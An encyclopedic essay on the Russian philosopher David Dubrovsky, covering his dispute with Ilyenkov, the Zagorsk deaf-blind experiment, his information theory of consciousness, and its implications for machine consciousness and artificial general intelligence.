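# David Dubrovsky on consciousness, artificial intelligence and Russian transhumanism

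## Dubrovsky's career and the dispute with Evald Ilyenkov

David Izrailevich Dubrovsky is a Soviet and Russian philosopher of mind who has worked mainly on how conscious experience relates to the brain since the second half of the 1950s. He is a chief research fellow at the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He turned 95 in March 2024, and the journal *Voprosy filosofii* ("Questions of Philosophy") marked the birthday with *The Match Must Go Ahead in Any Weather* (2024). His theory treats experience as information that the brain carries. Late in life, it led him into the philosophy of artificial intelligence and into the Russia 2045 movement, which hopes to continue human minds on artificial carriers. In 1968 he began a dispute with Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979), a leading Soviet Marxist philosopher, over what thoughts and meanings are and where they exist. Ilyenkov's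 followers continue the dispute today.

### From the lathe to the doctorate

Nearly all the details of Dubrovsky's early life come from Dubrovsky himself. He spent his first years in Orekhov, in the Zaporizhzhia region of Ukraine, where his father was a barber, and had finished five classes of school when the war came. He was in the active army at 14, according to Pirozhkova's *Philosophy and Karate-do*, an interview for his 85th birthday. According to a later interview, *Philosophy as a Profession and a Way of Life* (Dubrovsky and Reznik, 2019), he worked on a farm and at a factory lathe, served at the front, and was discharged in August 1945. He meant to study literature at Kiev University but found four applicants for every place, so he switched to philosophy, which had two. He says antisemitic personnel rules barred him from postgraduate study after he graduated. He taught logic and psychology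 at a school in what is now Donetsk, then metalwork when the schools dropped those subjects.

Dubrovsky was still teaching metalwork when he sent *Voprosy filosofii* the article it published in 1957. That year he got a job teaching philosophy at the Donetsk Medical Institute. Philosophers in Kiev then rejected his candidate's thesis (the lower of the two Soviet research degrees) for two years, saying it was not philosophy. It was accepted in 1962, after Dubrovsky went without an appointment to see the director of a physiology institute, who read the abstract and telephoned the university's rector. He earned his higher doctorate in 1969 with a thesis on what Soviet authors called the psychophysiological problem. In 1970 he moved to Moscow State University as a professor of philosophy, and in 1971 the Academy's publishing house published the thesis as a book, *Mental Phenomena and the Brain*.

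The Australian philosopher David Chalmers later gave this area its best-known label, the *hard problem of consciousness*, which is the question of why brain processes come with any experience at all. In a retrospective of his career in *Mind and Brain*, Dubrovsky (2024) asks how an experience can be connected with a physical process, and how it can make a body move, when it has no mass, energy or position in space. Chalmers's wording leaves aside the second question, which is about causes. Dubrovsky uses the term *subjective reality* for experience as it is for the person having it, from a toothache to the sense of being oneself. In Soviet philosophy, *the ideal* means whatever is non-material, such as thoughts, meanings and values, and has nothing to do with perfection. Dubrovsky identified the ideal with subjective reality, which Ilyenkov thought was a basic mistake.

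### Where the value of a coin exists

Dubrovsky opened the exchange in the eighth issue of *Voprosy filosofii* for 1968. Ilyenkov answered in the eleventh, under the title "Psyche and Brain", and Dubrovsky replied in the spring of 1969. Before the debate turned to the ideal, as Dubrovsky recalls in *To the 50th Anniversary of Debates with E.V. Ilyenkov* (2023), he complained that Ilyenkov and an ally, Felix Mikhailov, dismissed the relation of mind and brain as a positivist pseudo-problem and denied genes any part in forming a personality. He held only that genes play a substantial role, which teachers should take into account, and has protested ever since when critics change "substantial" to "decisive".

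A coin illustrates the disagreement over the ideal. Ilyenkov drew on Marx's analysis of value, and the main text for his side is his long essay "Dialectics of the Ideal", printed in the Ilyenkov issue of *Logos* (2009). On his view, a coin's value exists in the shared activity of making and exchanging things, and in the objects that people have drawn into that activity. Testing the metal will not reveal the value, and it is not in the owner's head either, since someone who believes a one-rouble coin is worth a hundred still gets only one rouble's worth of bread. The value is non-material, but each person has to learn it and take it into account as something outside them. Words work the same way. In *Thinking and Language in Ilyenkov's Logic* (2019), Maidansky, a philosopher at Belgorod and an editor of Ilyenkov's manuscripts, describes how the word arises as an intermediary in practical dealings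 with things. For example, a child learns what "spoon" means while eating with one.

The same coin can also illustrate Dubrovsky's side. If it lies buried in a hoard and everyone who knew it as money has died, only a metal disc remains. On his view, value has an effect only while somebody grasps it, and each act of grasping is an experience of a particular person with a working brain. In *The Phenomenon of Deaf-Blindness* (2018), Dubrovsky argues similarly that when the philosopher David Bakhurst sees a woman he knows, the image of her face exists for him only as long as a certain pattern of activity in his brain lasts. Bakhurst, who defends Ilyenkov, holds that mental properties belong to persons and not to brains, and that a person's thoughts are wherever the person is, in the library or in the pub. Dubrovsky sees no conflict in saying that the person is the one who thinks and that the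 thinking is also something the brain does.

The dispute also had a political side. According to Dubrovsky, Ilyenkov's camp left individual consciousness to psychology and kept only social consciousness, which the party policed, for philosophy. Dubrovsky wanted philosophy to study the individual mind again.

To some extent the two men were addressing different questions. A coin has a public price, and its holder is aware of that price. Ilyenkov's view accounts well for the price, since a holder can be wrong about it and examining that person's experience or brain would not settle the matter. But a complete account of buying and selling would still leave open Dubrovsky's question of why it feels like anything to hold a coin and know what it can buy, and calling that question a relic of positivism does not answer it. The remaining dispute is whether shared norms amount to anything beyond what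 individuals experience and do. Dubrovsky says that most of those who joined the debate in 1969 sided with him, but at a conference of Ilyenkov's admirers whose papers came out in 2016, one speaker called Ilyenkov's victory unconditional. Ilyenkov's position still has defenders. In the journal *Chelovek*, Korsakov (2025) restates Ilyenkov's picture of a person as a knot in the net of social relations, and treats transhumanism as the natural end of the technocratic thinking that Ilyenkov opposed.

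### Four students from Zagorsk

In the 1970s Ilyenkov thought he had experimental proof from a boarding school for deaf-blind children, which had opened in 1963 at Zagorsk, near Moscow, under Alexander Meshcheryakov. Bakhurst and Padden (1991), in *The Meshcheryakov Experiment*, count Meshcheryakov among the successors of Lev Vygotsky, the psychologist who traced specifically human abilities to dealings with other people. The teacher began by putting a spoon in the child's hand and moving the hand from bowl to mouth. Eventually the child would try to finish the movement alone. The teacher had to ease the guiding pressure at that moment, and the child then took over progressively earlier parts of the movement. Ilyenkov, who joined the work in 1967, believed that this process showed a human self gradually coming into being.

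Four pupils of the school went on to the psychology faculty of Moscow State University and graduated in 1977. That year Ilyenkov wrote in *Kommunist*, the journal of the party's Central Committee, that at the start "there is no psyche at all, and it does not arise 'by itself'". He argued that nature supplies only the simplest organic needs and that upbringing has to create the rest. He named the four graduates as people in whom anyone could see the result.

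Their medical histories matter a great deal here. Sorokin, Darinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Zagorsk Experiment and the Fate of the Scientist*, give these:

| Student | Sight | Hearing | Came to Zagorsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Suvorov (1953–2024) | fell sharply by age 4 | declined by age 9 | in 1964, aged 10 or 11 |
| Yuri Lerner (1946–2003) | lost at 4 | lost at 7 | at 17 |
| Natalia Korneeva (born 1949) | impaired after an illness at 2½ | began to fail after 11 | at 13 |
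| Sergei Sirotkin (1949–2021) | wholly lost at 5 | hard of hearing from birth | at 14 |

None of the four students, then, was born deaf-blind. Korneeva had attended an ordinary school and then one for the blind, and Lerner had studied the primary-school course at home with a teacher. It is less clear how much sight and hearing they still had as students. Dubrovsky says that two of them kept some sight and two some hearing, and that Suvorov and Lerner travelled alone on public transport, to Ilyenkov's annoyance. Ilyenkov told a meeting at the Institute of Philosophy that two of the four were not totally deaf-blind. Neither statement, as reported, makes clear which senses each of the four retained. In *Lessons of the Zagorsk Experiment* (2015), Suvorov calls himself a late-deafened blind man with intact speech, who uses a hearing aid for a rough sense of the noise around him.

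Dubrovsky's own summary errs in the opposite direction. He writes that all four lost both senses fairly late, after they had developed speech, which does not fit Sirotkin's hearing or Korneeva's sight. He also says that Ilyenkov passed them off as deaf-blind from birth, but the words "from birth" do not appear in the passages Dubrovsky quotes from the 1977 article. They appear in a 1980 article by the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin, who cited Ilyenkov.

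Sirotkin gave the most damaging testimony. In February 1988 he delivered the main report, written with the specialist E. K. Shakenova, at a conference Dubrovsky had organised. The proceedings came out in 1989. As Dubrovsky quotes them, Sirotkin described a painful conflict with Ilyenkov, who "consciously hid certain facts in the name of the purity of the experiment". Sirotkin granted that the motives were good, but said that a holy lie grows into a real one and that deaf-blind people suffer for it. Dubrovsky was not a neutral host, but the report is harder to dismiss because the director of the Institute of Defectology, whose staff had worked with the four, gave it the institute's backing.

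The fullest reply comes from Maidansky (2019), in *Education and Nature*. He argues that Ilyenkov used "psyche" in a narrow, technical sense, to mean the ability to search the surroundings for what one needs and to find one's way by images of outside things. Every newborn starts without a psyche in that sense. He also denies that anything was concealed, since thousands of readers knew the case histories from Meshcheryakov's book, and Ilyenkov wrote in 1975 that illness had struck all four in childhood. (Ilyenkov also wrote that it took sight and hearing at once, which is wrong for all four.) Maidansky adds that a theorist may abstract from untidy facts, as Newton did with motion in a straight line.

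Some of this is fair, since the technical definition makes the doctrine much less absurd than its critics suggest. But the four still don't prove it, because a girl who had sat in an ordinary classroom did not start from zero under this definition or any other. Maidansky more or less concedes this. He accepts that all four had personalities before they lost their sight and hearing, that the school never brought anyone from zero to the heights of culture, and that Ilyenkov was wrong to call the experiment decisive.

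Suvorov defended the experiment to the end without answering Sirotkin by name. He argued that people make up for deaf-blindness by making culture their own, not through remnants of sight or hearing, and that whether they read by eye or in Braille is a detail. This is persuasive as a description of his own life, but he had learned to speak by ear before he lost his hearing. He says himself that children who lack that stage must jump straight from gestures to alphabets, which holds back their speech. He adds that deaf-blind children very often grow up with only a slight command of culture, and blames isolation. He may be right, but someone who thinks early hearing matters a great deal would expect the same outcome.

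So the case supports much less than Ilyenkov claimed. It shows that people who can barely see or hear can earn a university degree with patient teaching through touch, which few had believed in 1970. It does not show a mind being built from nothing, and it cannot rule out a role for genes, since all four students had human genes. The biologist Alexander Malinovsky recognized this at once. He pointed out that the Chinese primrose flowers red or white depending on the temperature, and that the plant's heredity fixes this range of responses. A child's inborn capacities might likewise develop very differently in different social surroundings.

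The case provides no evidence about the ideal, and would not have done so even with perfect subjects, because it concerns how a mind comes about. If teachers had made every one of Suvorov's abilities, his experience of a poem could still depend wholly on his brain, as Dubrovsky holds, and if the abilities were inborn, the rouble would still be worth a rouble whatever he felt about it.

### What the dispute cost

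Dubrovsky blames Ilyenkov's supporters for much of the trouble in his Soviet career, though most of it is known only from his own account. He had to defend his doctoral thesis three times before a dissertation council and a fourth time before the state commission that confirmed degrees. Still, he had the degree within about a year of starting the dispute, and a Moscow chair soon after.

The authorities kept Dubrovsky from attending a philosophy congress in Düsseldorf that had invited him as main speaker in a section on consciousness and the brain. He dates this to 1976, though he probably means the World Congress of Philosophy, which met there in 1978. The Hungarian neurophysiologist János Szentágothai, who had read the abstract, then planned a symposium on Dubrovsky's theory and invited the Nobel laureate Roger Sperry. The university held the travel papers for five months, Szentágothai moved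 the date three times, and the symposium never took place. Dubrovsky calls this the worst harm the university did him.

Dubrovsky faced serious danger in 1980 because of what he had said about the Zagorsk experiment. He says that a teacher of the four students had shown him their records, and that he had begun telling lecture audiences the famous result was a falsification. The university's party committee summoned him over an anonymous letter forwarded by an editor at *Kommunist*. About two months later, the journal printed Dubinin's article on biological and social inheritance. In it, Dubinin attacked at length Dubrovsky's work on "deciphering" the brain codes of mental states and accused him of openly revising the Marxist-Leninist view of consciousness. A philosophy professor could be dismissed over such an accusation, so Dubrovsky made plans to go back to working at a lathe.

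The article was published in the eleventh issue for 1980, but the account of its origin comes from Dubrovsky. He says that the journal's staff wrote the attack and inserted it with Dubinin's consent, and he names two friends of Ilyenkov's as the organisers. He doubts that Ilyenkov was involved, and the dates support this for the article itself, since Ilyenkov had died in March 1979. Vladimir Gott, chief editor of the journal *Filosofskie nauki* ("Philosophical Sciences"), where Dubrovsky ran a department, spoke to a secretary of the Central Committee, and the matter went no further. Dubrovsky kept both jobs, but colleagues avoided him and his subject until the reforms of the later 1980s.

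By then he was at the Institute of Philosophy. In a 2021 self-report, *On the Results of Work on the Main Theoretical Questions of the "Hard Problem of Consciousness"*, he complains that in his 35 years there nobody had acknowledged the importance of his theory. He contrasts this with the hundred or so messages that followed an English-language article of 2019, including 16 invitations to speak at conferences and more than 20 to join editorial boards. The messages came from fields as far apart as neurosurgery and neuropharmacology, so they look more like the bulk mail that journals and conference organisers send to recent authors than assessments of his theory.

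In the 21st century, Dubrovsky helped found the Academy's council on the methodology of artificial intelligence and, by his count, was its unpaid co-chair for 18 years. A 2024 greeting in *Filosofskie nauki* for his 95th birthday instead lists him as deputy chair, and also as the journal's chief editor. *The Dialectics of the Ideal*, an article from April 2026, tries to combine his theory with Ilyenkov's in a notion of "individual cognitive sovereignty". It gives birth and death years for Ilyenkov but only a birth year, 1929, for Dubrovsky.

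## The argument that experience is information carried by the brain

*"The Hard Problem of Consciousness". Theoretical Solution of Its Main Questions* (2019), the article that brought Dubrovsky the invitations, contains the most compact version of his theory. He argues from three premises to conclusions about the brain, action, free will and evolution. The third premise is the most open to doubt.

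### Three premises and a white square

Suppose a tachistoscope, a device that shows pictures very briefly, flashes a white square on a black background to someone in a dark room. Dubrovsky calls such a brief experience a "quantum" of perception and recommends it to experimenters because it has a definite content and duration. He labels the experience A and the accompanying brain process X. The puzzle is how A and X are connected when only X has physical properties.

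By "information" Dubrovsky means the content of a message or signal, a usage he takes from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. His premises are these:

1. Information exists only in a physical carrier.
2. Information is *invariant* with respect to the physical properties of its carrier. The news that rain is coming tomorrow can travel by speech, in writing or in Morse code.
3. An experience can count as information about its object.

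He says no evidence has refuted the first two, and describes the third as "an intuitively acceptable agreement" that everyday and scientific experience confirm.

Seeing the square is information about the square (third premise), so it must have a carrier (first premise). According to neuroscience, that carrier is a pattern of brain activity, X. Because other carriers could have held the same information (second premise), nobody could deduce from the physics of X alone that it carries the sight of a square, just as nobody could deduce from the shape of the ink that "rain" means rain. The link between X and the information it carries comes from the history of the species and of the person.

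Dubrovsky calls this link *code dependence* and calls X the code of A. He holds that the two occur at the same time, that the flash causes both, and that they correspond one to one, but he denies that X causes A. Some code dependences last for a single action and others for a lifetime, while the genetic code has lasted as long as life on Earth. In each case a different code could have arisen, but the organism now relies on the one it has.

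One-to-one correspondence seems to conflict with invariance, which allows A many carriers. The two are consistent if the correspondence holds within one brain over a limited period, and invariance holds across brains, periods and materials. Dubrovsky seems to intend something like this, since he wants experimenters to repeat the flash, first with one viewer and then with several, and look for what the instances of X have in common.

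If information always comes in some code, decoding can only mean turning one code into another. A *natural* code, in Dubrovsky's terms, is one that a system can use directly. We recognize a friend's smile at once, without working it out from the movements of the face. An *alien* code, such as an unknown language, is useless to the system until something converts it into a natural one. For the person watching the square, X is natural in that it presents the square automatically, but alien in that the viewer has no idea where X is or how it is built, and cannot feel it working. This is why Dubrovsky says we have information in "pure" form, meaning that we are aware of the content but never of its carrier.

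In what Dubrovsky calls the direct task, a researcher starts with the code, such as a recording of the viewer's brain, and works out the information it carries, such as what the viewer saw. In the reverse task, the researcher starts with the information, since the viewer can report a white square, and looks for its carrier. Dubrovsky thinks the reverse task dominates the study of consciousness and is harder, because invariance leaves several possible carriers.

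To narrow the search, he proposes using a description of A as a first model of X. He argues that every experience involves memory and pairs "I" with "not-I", as when the square appears to me. He adds six "parameters": time, content, form, truth, value and activity. The sight of the square lasts a moment, has a square as its content and belongs to the class of visual perceptions. The viewer accepts or doubts it, cares about it or doesn't, and may be ready to press a button. He concludes that X should contain a mechanism for each of these.

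This is a useful checklist for an experimenter who has described the experience too vaguely, which Dubrovsky says is common. But a code can correspond to something without sharing its structure, as when a short sentence describes a long war. Only experiments can settle whether the brain has a separate mechanism for, say, truth.

### What the student responds to

Dubrovsky also has to explain how an experience can move a body. His example is a student who comes when a teacher says "Come up to me!" He argues that the student responds to the information the words carry, not their loudness or pitch, because other words or quite different signals would have had the same effect. Dubrovsky calls this *information causation*, and he treats mental causation as the kind in which the information is an experience. If our viewer presses a button on seeing the square, the sight of the square starts a chain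 of code transformations that ends with the finger moving.

An obvious objection appeals to *causal closure*, the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Sound waves move the student's eardrums, nerve cells fire and muscles contract, and no stage seems to require a meaning. Anastasia Zhudina, a postgraduate at Moscow State University, reports in *Information Concepts of Consciousness* (2024) that Dubrovsky rejects the principle in this form because he thinks some causes are not physical. In *On the Concepts of Mental Causation and Informational Causation* (2025), Dubrovsky argues that the physical properties of the cause fix the effect in ordinary physical causation but are not enough to do so in information causation, because the same information can have physically different carriers.

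This doesn't follow. A vending machine lets people pay for the same chocolate bar with coins, a card or a phone. These payments have little in common physically, so explaining why they all work requires knowing about prices and accounts. Yet each individual sale has a complete physical explanation. In the same way, invariance shows that the teacher's particular sounds were not necessary to bring the student over, but not that they were insufficient, given the student's brain as it was.

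Information causation therefore adds to the explanation a pattern that holds across different carriers, which a list of nerve impulses would leave out. It is much less clear that it adds another cause, because Dubrovsky explains how the mental can act on the brain by saying that the brain system carrying an experience acts on other brain systems. A strict physicalist could fully accept that account.

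Zhudina concludes that the theory is a version of the identity theory, on which experiences simply are brain processes. The sight of the square would then be X, and could move a finger because X can. She regards this as an advantage, because it would solve the problem of mental causation. She repeated this reading in 2025, and Dubrovsky replied that she had attributed to him a belief in a "pure" mental phenomenon, cut off from the brain, and that no such thing exists. He says that every experience is carried by a brain process, but that a description of a function is logically independent of a description of the physics. He also points out that Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, who defined mental states by what they do, attacked the identity theory on similar grounds.

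Dubrovsky is right that invariance counts against identifying a type of experience with a single type of brain process. But a philosopher can reject that identity and still accept causal closure, so his reply does not successfully defend the non-physical cause. His best-known Russian critic, Vadim Vasilyev, also wants the mind to make a difference, but argues for it more carefully. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and Two Arguments for Interactionism*, Vasilyev keeps closure and gives up *local supervenience*, the assumption that the physical facts here and now fix a person's mental state.

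Dubrovsky's account of free will builds on the same idea. If the sight of the square reminds the viewer of a window, experience A has led to experience B, and A's carrier in the brain, X, has turned into B's carrier, Y. Someone who can move from one thought to another at will is therefore controlling their own brain processes, though without feeling it. Dubrovsky assigns this ability to the "Ego-system", a part of the brain's organisation that embodies a person's inherited and acquired dispositions. A free act is one that this system itself determines. He claims freedom only for some cases, since pain and many emotions arise whether we want them or not.

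This makes Dubrovsky a compatibilist: he thinks an act can be both determined and free. His position gives a reasonable account of the difference between raising an arm and having it jerked upwards. But some people doubt free will because nobody chooses their own genes and upbringing, and his position will not satisfy them, since the Ego-system consists of exactly those things. Dubrovsky says that anyone who denies free will disowns responsibility for everything they do, including the denial. That consequence may be uncomfortable, but it isn't evidence that the denial is false.

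### Why it does not all go on in the dark

So far, the theory would work equally well for a brain that felt nothing. Chalmers asks why the processing of information in the brain does not simply "go on in the dark". Dubrovsky answered in a 2007 *Voprosy filosofii* article whose title includes this phrase, and the 2019 article gives a shorter version of his answer.

Dubrovsky's hypothesis is that experience arose to solve a problem of coordination in many-celled animals. The first many-celled organisms had to coordinate their cells without wrecking the rigid programme that each cell had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Animals that moved about in changing surroundings also had to do this quickly, while plants, which stay in one place, did not need experience. Experience gives the animal a single, quickly usable picture of what matters, and at later stages it allows the animal to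 delay an action, try it out in imagination and predict the result. Animals never evolved a sense of their own brain codes, because an animal that has to find food needs the information and gains nothing from knowing what carries it.

He also proposes a two-step mechanism. First, information reaches the Ego-system but is not yet experienced. Then the brain forms a higher-order natural code, which carries information about that information, and the content becomes accessible to the self. With the white square, signals from the eye reach the visual cortex, combine with information from memory about what such signals mean, and circulate. Dubrovsky takes this account from the Russian physiologist Alexei Ivanitsky, who describes sensation as an act of "information synthesis". Dubrovsky says it is up to neuroscience to explain how the circulation creates experience.

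Asked why the brain does not just represent the information, Dubrovsky answers that experience combines representation with control, and lets the self use the information easily, quickly and voluntarily. This is a good account of what experience is for, but it assumes that a process without experience could not do the same job. Natural selection would favour any process that did the job, with or without experience. According to Zhudina, the 2007 article addresses this objection directly. Chalmers had argued that we can conceive of a *zombie*, a creature physically identical to a human being that has no experience. Dubrovsky replied that anything with all the functional abilities of a human being must be conscious, and called it doubtful that all human activity could occur without experience. He may be right, but this reply states his conclusion without arguing for it.

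Zhudina thinks the two men are partly discussing different things. Chalmers separates what a mental state does from how it feels, and accepts that his zombie would have the functions without the feeling. Dubrovsky defines subjective reality as information that the brain uses to control behaviour, which is what Chalmers calls awareness and places among the "easy" problems. On her reading, Dubrovsky's theory may solve an easy problem but leaves the hard one open.

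Chalmers has his own information theory of consciousness. He takes information in the sense of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as a state selected from a range of possible states, and suggests that the same information can be realised both physically and in experience. For example, the brain distinguishes white from black and square from circle, and the viewer's experience contains the same distinctions. Chalmers treats this pairing as a basic feature of the world and does not try to derive experience from the physical side. But physical systems everywhere contain information in Shannon's sense, so he has to answer whether they all have experience too. Dubrovsky complains that Chalmers ended up defending panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature, which Dubrovsky regards as a disguised form of dualism. He also objects when critics stress the two theories'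 similarity, and points out that he defended his first thesis on these questions in 1962, four years before Chalmers was born.

Dubrovsky prefers to restrict information to living and other self-organising systems, so he doesn't have to accept that stones are conscious. But he then needs the third premise, which is ambiguous. If it means only that an experience has content, it is hard to deny, since the sight of the square does inform the viewer about the square. Yet Dubrovsky accepts that plenty of information in the brain has content and never becomes conscious. If the premise means that an experience is nothing more than information of a certain kind, it assumes what needs explaining. His argument needs the weaker reading to make the premise acceptable and the stronger one to reach a solution. He himself objects to this sort of move in *Consciousness as a Subject of Neurophysiological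 Research*, where he says that dualists who simply postulate an interaction between mind and matter create only the illusion of having explained it.

Viktor Allakhverdov, a psychologist at St Petersburg State University, does not see how "information about information" could close the gap, as Dubrovsky proposes. In 2017 Dubrovsky had attacked him for treating consciousness as an unsolved riddle, asking what Allakhverdov could be writing about if nobody knew what it was. Allakhverdov replied in *The Thorny Way to Consciousness* (2020) that everyone is acquainted with consciousness, but we lack a theory of it. He compares Dubrovsky's proposal with a model by the psychologist Axel Cleeremans, in which one neural network processes information about the world and a second network studies the first. He says engineers could build this on a computer, but asks whether the computer would then be aware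 of anything.

Allakhverdov also rejects explanations that appeal to survival. He argues that an animal that cannot survive without a mind will die before it evolves one, and that if the mind appeared earlier by chance, its origin remains unexplained. The same argument would wrongly rule out an evolutionary explanation of eyes, which developed through many slightly useful stages. His other objection is stronger, but it also applies to his own theory. He holds that mind and consciousness exist to check the results of cognition, and that a successful check produces a signal that the person experiences, but he doesn't explain why that signal should feel like anything either.

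The "pure" form of information, in which we never notice the carrier, is compatible with opposing views of experience. Dennett (2018), in *Facing Up to the Hard Question of Consciousness*, quotes a correspondent, Richard Power, who says that we can experience both the canvas and the scene of a painting, but only the content of our inner representations. Dennett thinks this explains why people wrongly believe in a special inner medium with felt qualities of its own. He would replace the hard problem with the question of what happens after some content becomes conscious. Dubrovsky, by contrast, takes the felt quality as real and asks how the brain carries it.

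### What a brain decoder finds

Dubrovsky thinks experiments support his view, and the 2019 article cites two well-known ones. In 2008 Miyawaki and colleagues reconstructed simple black-and-white images from brain scans of people looking at them, and in 2011 Nishimoto and colleagues did something similar with film clips.

Later work has also decoded inner speech. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses*, worked with four people severely paralysed by motor neurone disease or a stroke. Electrodes in the motor cortex recorded nerve activity while the participants imagined saying sentences, and a computer turned the recordings into words from a vocabulary of 125,000, getting up to 74% of them right. It could also detect numbers when participants silently counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had told them to use inner speech.

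Results like these support the modest part of the theory, that brain activity carries information about what a person sees or silently says. The relation is stable enough for a machine to learn. In Dubrovsky's terms, the decoder turns an alien code into words or pictures, which the researcher reads with their own natural code. But the machine learns only which signals go with which contents. If the participants had produced the same signals and felt nothing, the decoder would have performed just as well. Similarly, recovering a photograph from a memory card is not evidence that the card saw anything.

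Successful decoding does not complete the reverse task either. A decoder can guess the content from only part of the signal, and the brain may rely on quite different features. Dubrovsky himself calls a brain scan a very indirect expression of the real code, and the reconstruction of images only a first step. In *Neurophilosophy and the Problem of Consciousness* (2015), he warns that many correlations reveal neither a cause nor a functional dependence, and calls his own theory tentative.

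Dubrovsky also argues that social life depends on each person's inner world being relatively closed to others, and that fully deciphering the brain's codes would end this. He asks what would happen if someone opened a mind against its owner's will, or if only some people became readable. He then imagines everyone becoming open at once, including those who run political and economic institutions, so that nobody can deceive anybody. The unequal case seems the more realistic danger, since whoever owned the equipment would presumably keep their own minds closed. Kunz and colleagues addressed a small version of the problem of unwanted decoding by making their decoder start only when the participant thought of a password, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

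### Letters and critics

In his 2021 self-report, Dubrovsky explains how the 2019 article came about. A journal had translated an earlier article of his on free will without his knowledge, and about ten others then asked him for something similar. *AIMS Neuroscience*, which had asked twice, published the article. Many messages followed, and another journal approached him three times and immediately printed the piece he sent. In his 2024 retrospective, he treats the response as a sign that neuroscience badly needs theory. It may well need theory, but the invitations are not evidence that the editors accepted the third premise.

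Fewer people abroad had taken a substantive interest in the theory earlier. In 1987 the American philosopher Joseph Margolis arranged for a translation of one of Dubrovsky's articles on decoding and wrote an introduction to it. By Dubrovsky's account, Roger Sperry supported the theory and wrote an essay for a volume that Dubrovsky edited in 1994.

Most of the detailed debate about the theory has been in Russian. Vasilyev analysed it at length and sharply in a 2009 book, and Dubrovsky replied just as sharply. The two stayed on good terms, and Vasilyev later wrote a cover line for a reissue of one of Dubrovsky's books, saying that it had anticipated many modern theories of consciousness. In 2017 Petr Abramov reviewed the theory's strengths and problems in *Filosofskie nauki*. Malofeykin (2025), in *Current Discussions About the "Consciousness – Brain" Problem*, is more enthusiastic. He hopes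 that the parameters of time, content and form could help computers avoid a "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities to check grows too fast, but he offers no algorithm for this.

These critics and admirers are better evidence of the theory's standing than invitations are, because they have had to say what they think it claims. Dubrovsky appears to value them. He ends his reply to Zhudina by calling her stubborn, daring and not yet experienced enough, but says that even criticism at her level is useful because it makes him think again about the weaknesses of his theory, some of which he already knows.

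## What the theory says about machine minds

Dubrovsky's theory allows for a conscious machine. It relies on *isofunctionalism*, a principle he credits to Alan Turing, which holds that systems made of different materials can perform the same functions. As Marinosyan (2025) explains in *The Significance of D.I. Dubrovsky's Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory treats subjective reality as a functional property of a self-organising system in the brain. Since other materials can carry the same information and perform the same functions, nothing in principle rules out subjective reality in a suitable non-biological system.

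### What isofunctionalism permits

At most, the principle shows that a conscious machine is conceivable. Whether anyone can build one depends on what organisation it would need and whether available materials could sustain it. The principle also does not provide the evidence about present AI needed to determine whether it is conscious.

Even conceivability depends on the premise that experience is a functional property, which is as doubtful as the claim that an experience is nothing more than information. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, questions a related assumption, computational functionalism, roughly the idea that computation is sufficient for consciousness. An artificial heart of metal and plastic pumps blood, as isofunctionalism would predict, but a computer model of a heart does not. If experience is more like pumping than like calculating, a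 "suitable" system might have to share a good deal with living things. Dubrovsky could accept this without giving up his principle, but the principle would then give much less support to the idea that computers could be conscious.

His earlier position appears in *Consciousness, Brain, Artificial Intelligence* (2007), a collection that sets out his theory in debate with Russian and foreign philosophers and includes his reply to Chalmers. According to Tanyushina's *General Artificial Intelligence, Information and Consciousness* (2024), he argued in the collection that an agent needs subjective experience to perform its "integral" functions, including the sensory, motor and cognitive functions by which an organism keeps itself whole. Together with isofunctionalism, this implies that a machine with all these functions would be conscious. It doesn't imply that a chatbot is conscious, since people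 and other machines keep a chatbot running.

It is also unclear what evidence would settle a particular case. Dubrovsky attributes subjective reality to animals partly because their minds share features and an evolutionary origin with ours. Elsewhere he mentions experiments in which dogs received hallucinogens. A language model does not share that origin, and it has learned from human writing how conscious beings describe themselves. *AI and Consciousness* cites a survey from 2024 in which a quarter of the 582 AI researchers who took part thought AI would be conscious within a decade, and 70% thought so for 2100, though they may have had quite different ideas of what they were predicting.

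### What Turing left out

In *The Task of the Creation of Artificial General Intelligence and the Problem of Consciousness* (2021), Dubrovsky asks what engineers could learn from consciousness. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) he means AI that approaches the functional abilities of human intelligence. Sberbank, a large Russian bank, had proposed a project to develop AGI, and Dubrovsky took part in the expert discussions. Some prominent specialists in those discussions thought that improving existing methods would be enough and that bringing in consciousness would only cause confusion.

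According to Dubrovsky and Bulov's summary of a round table held in Moscow in January 2019, Dubrovsky said that breakthroughs in AI depended on a thorough study of consciousness. Another speaker, A. Yu. Alekseev, reported the opposite opinion, that a robot only has to perform its functions and needs no inner world.

Dubrovsky traces that opinion to Turing's method, which treats intelligence as the performance of tasks. A researcher states a problem and writes a program to solve it, without having to ask what thinking is like for the person who does it. Dubrovsky credits this method with opening the computer age but thinks AGI also needs research on consciousness as a source of designs. His "post-Turing methodology" combines this research with Turing's emphasis on functions. Dubrovsky supervised Albert Efimov's 2020 thesis on post-Turing robotics, and Efimov later became his co-author.

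In the 2021 article, Dubrovsky responds mainly to a Russian book on AGI with a foreword by Sberbank's head, Herman Gref. Its contributors argue that computers became superhuman at narrow tasks without consciousness, so making them more general need not require it either. Dubrovsky calls this a weighty argument. But the contributors also expect an AGI to examine its own thinking and to have an image of itself as part of the world. He thinks a designer could in theory provide these abilities without reproducing subjective reality, or how conscious thinking feels. Somebody would first have to describe the relevant operations of conscious thought precisely enough for engineers to build working analogues.

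This is hard to reconcile with the 2007 position. If an agent needs experience for its integral functions, analogues without experience should fail at some of them. If they succeed, Dubrovsky loses his reason for denying that a zombie could do everything we do. He could avoid the conflict by saying that a partial copy works without feeling and a complete one does not, but he would then have to say at what point a copy needs feeling. Tanyushina describes subjective reality as a "necessary quality" of AGI in a section heading, which fits the 2007 claim better than the 2021 advice.

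Dubrovsky also says that AI specialists who ignore consciousness forget that they already have the abilities they want to build, and use them at work every day. But his own theory holds that we never notice the brain processes behind our thoughts, so an engineer could learn from introspection what a system should achieve, but perhaps very little about how to achieve it.

### Two kinds of mapping

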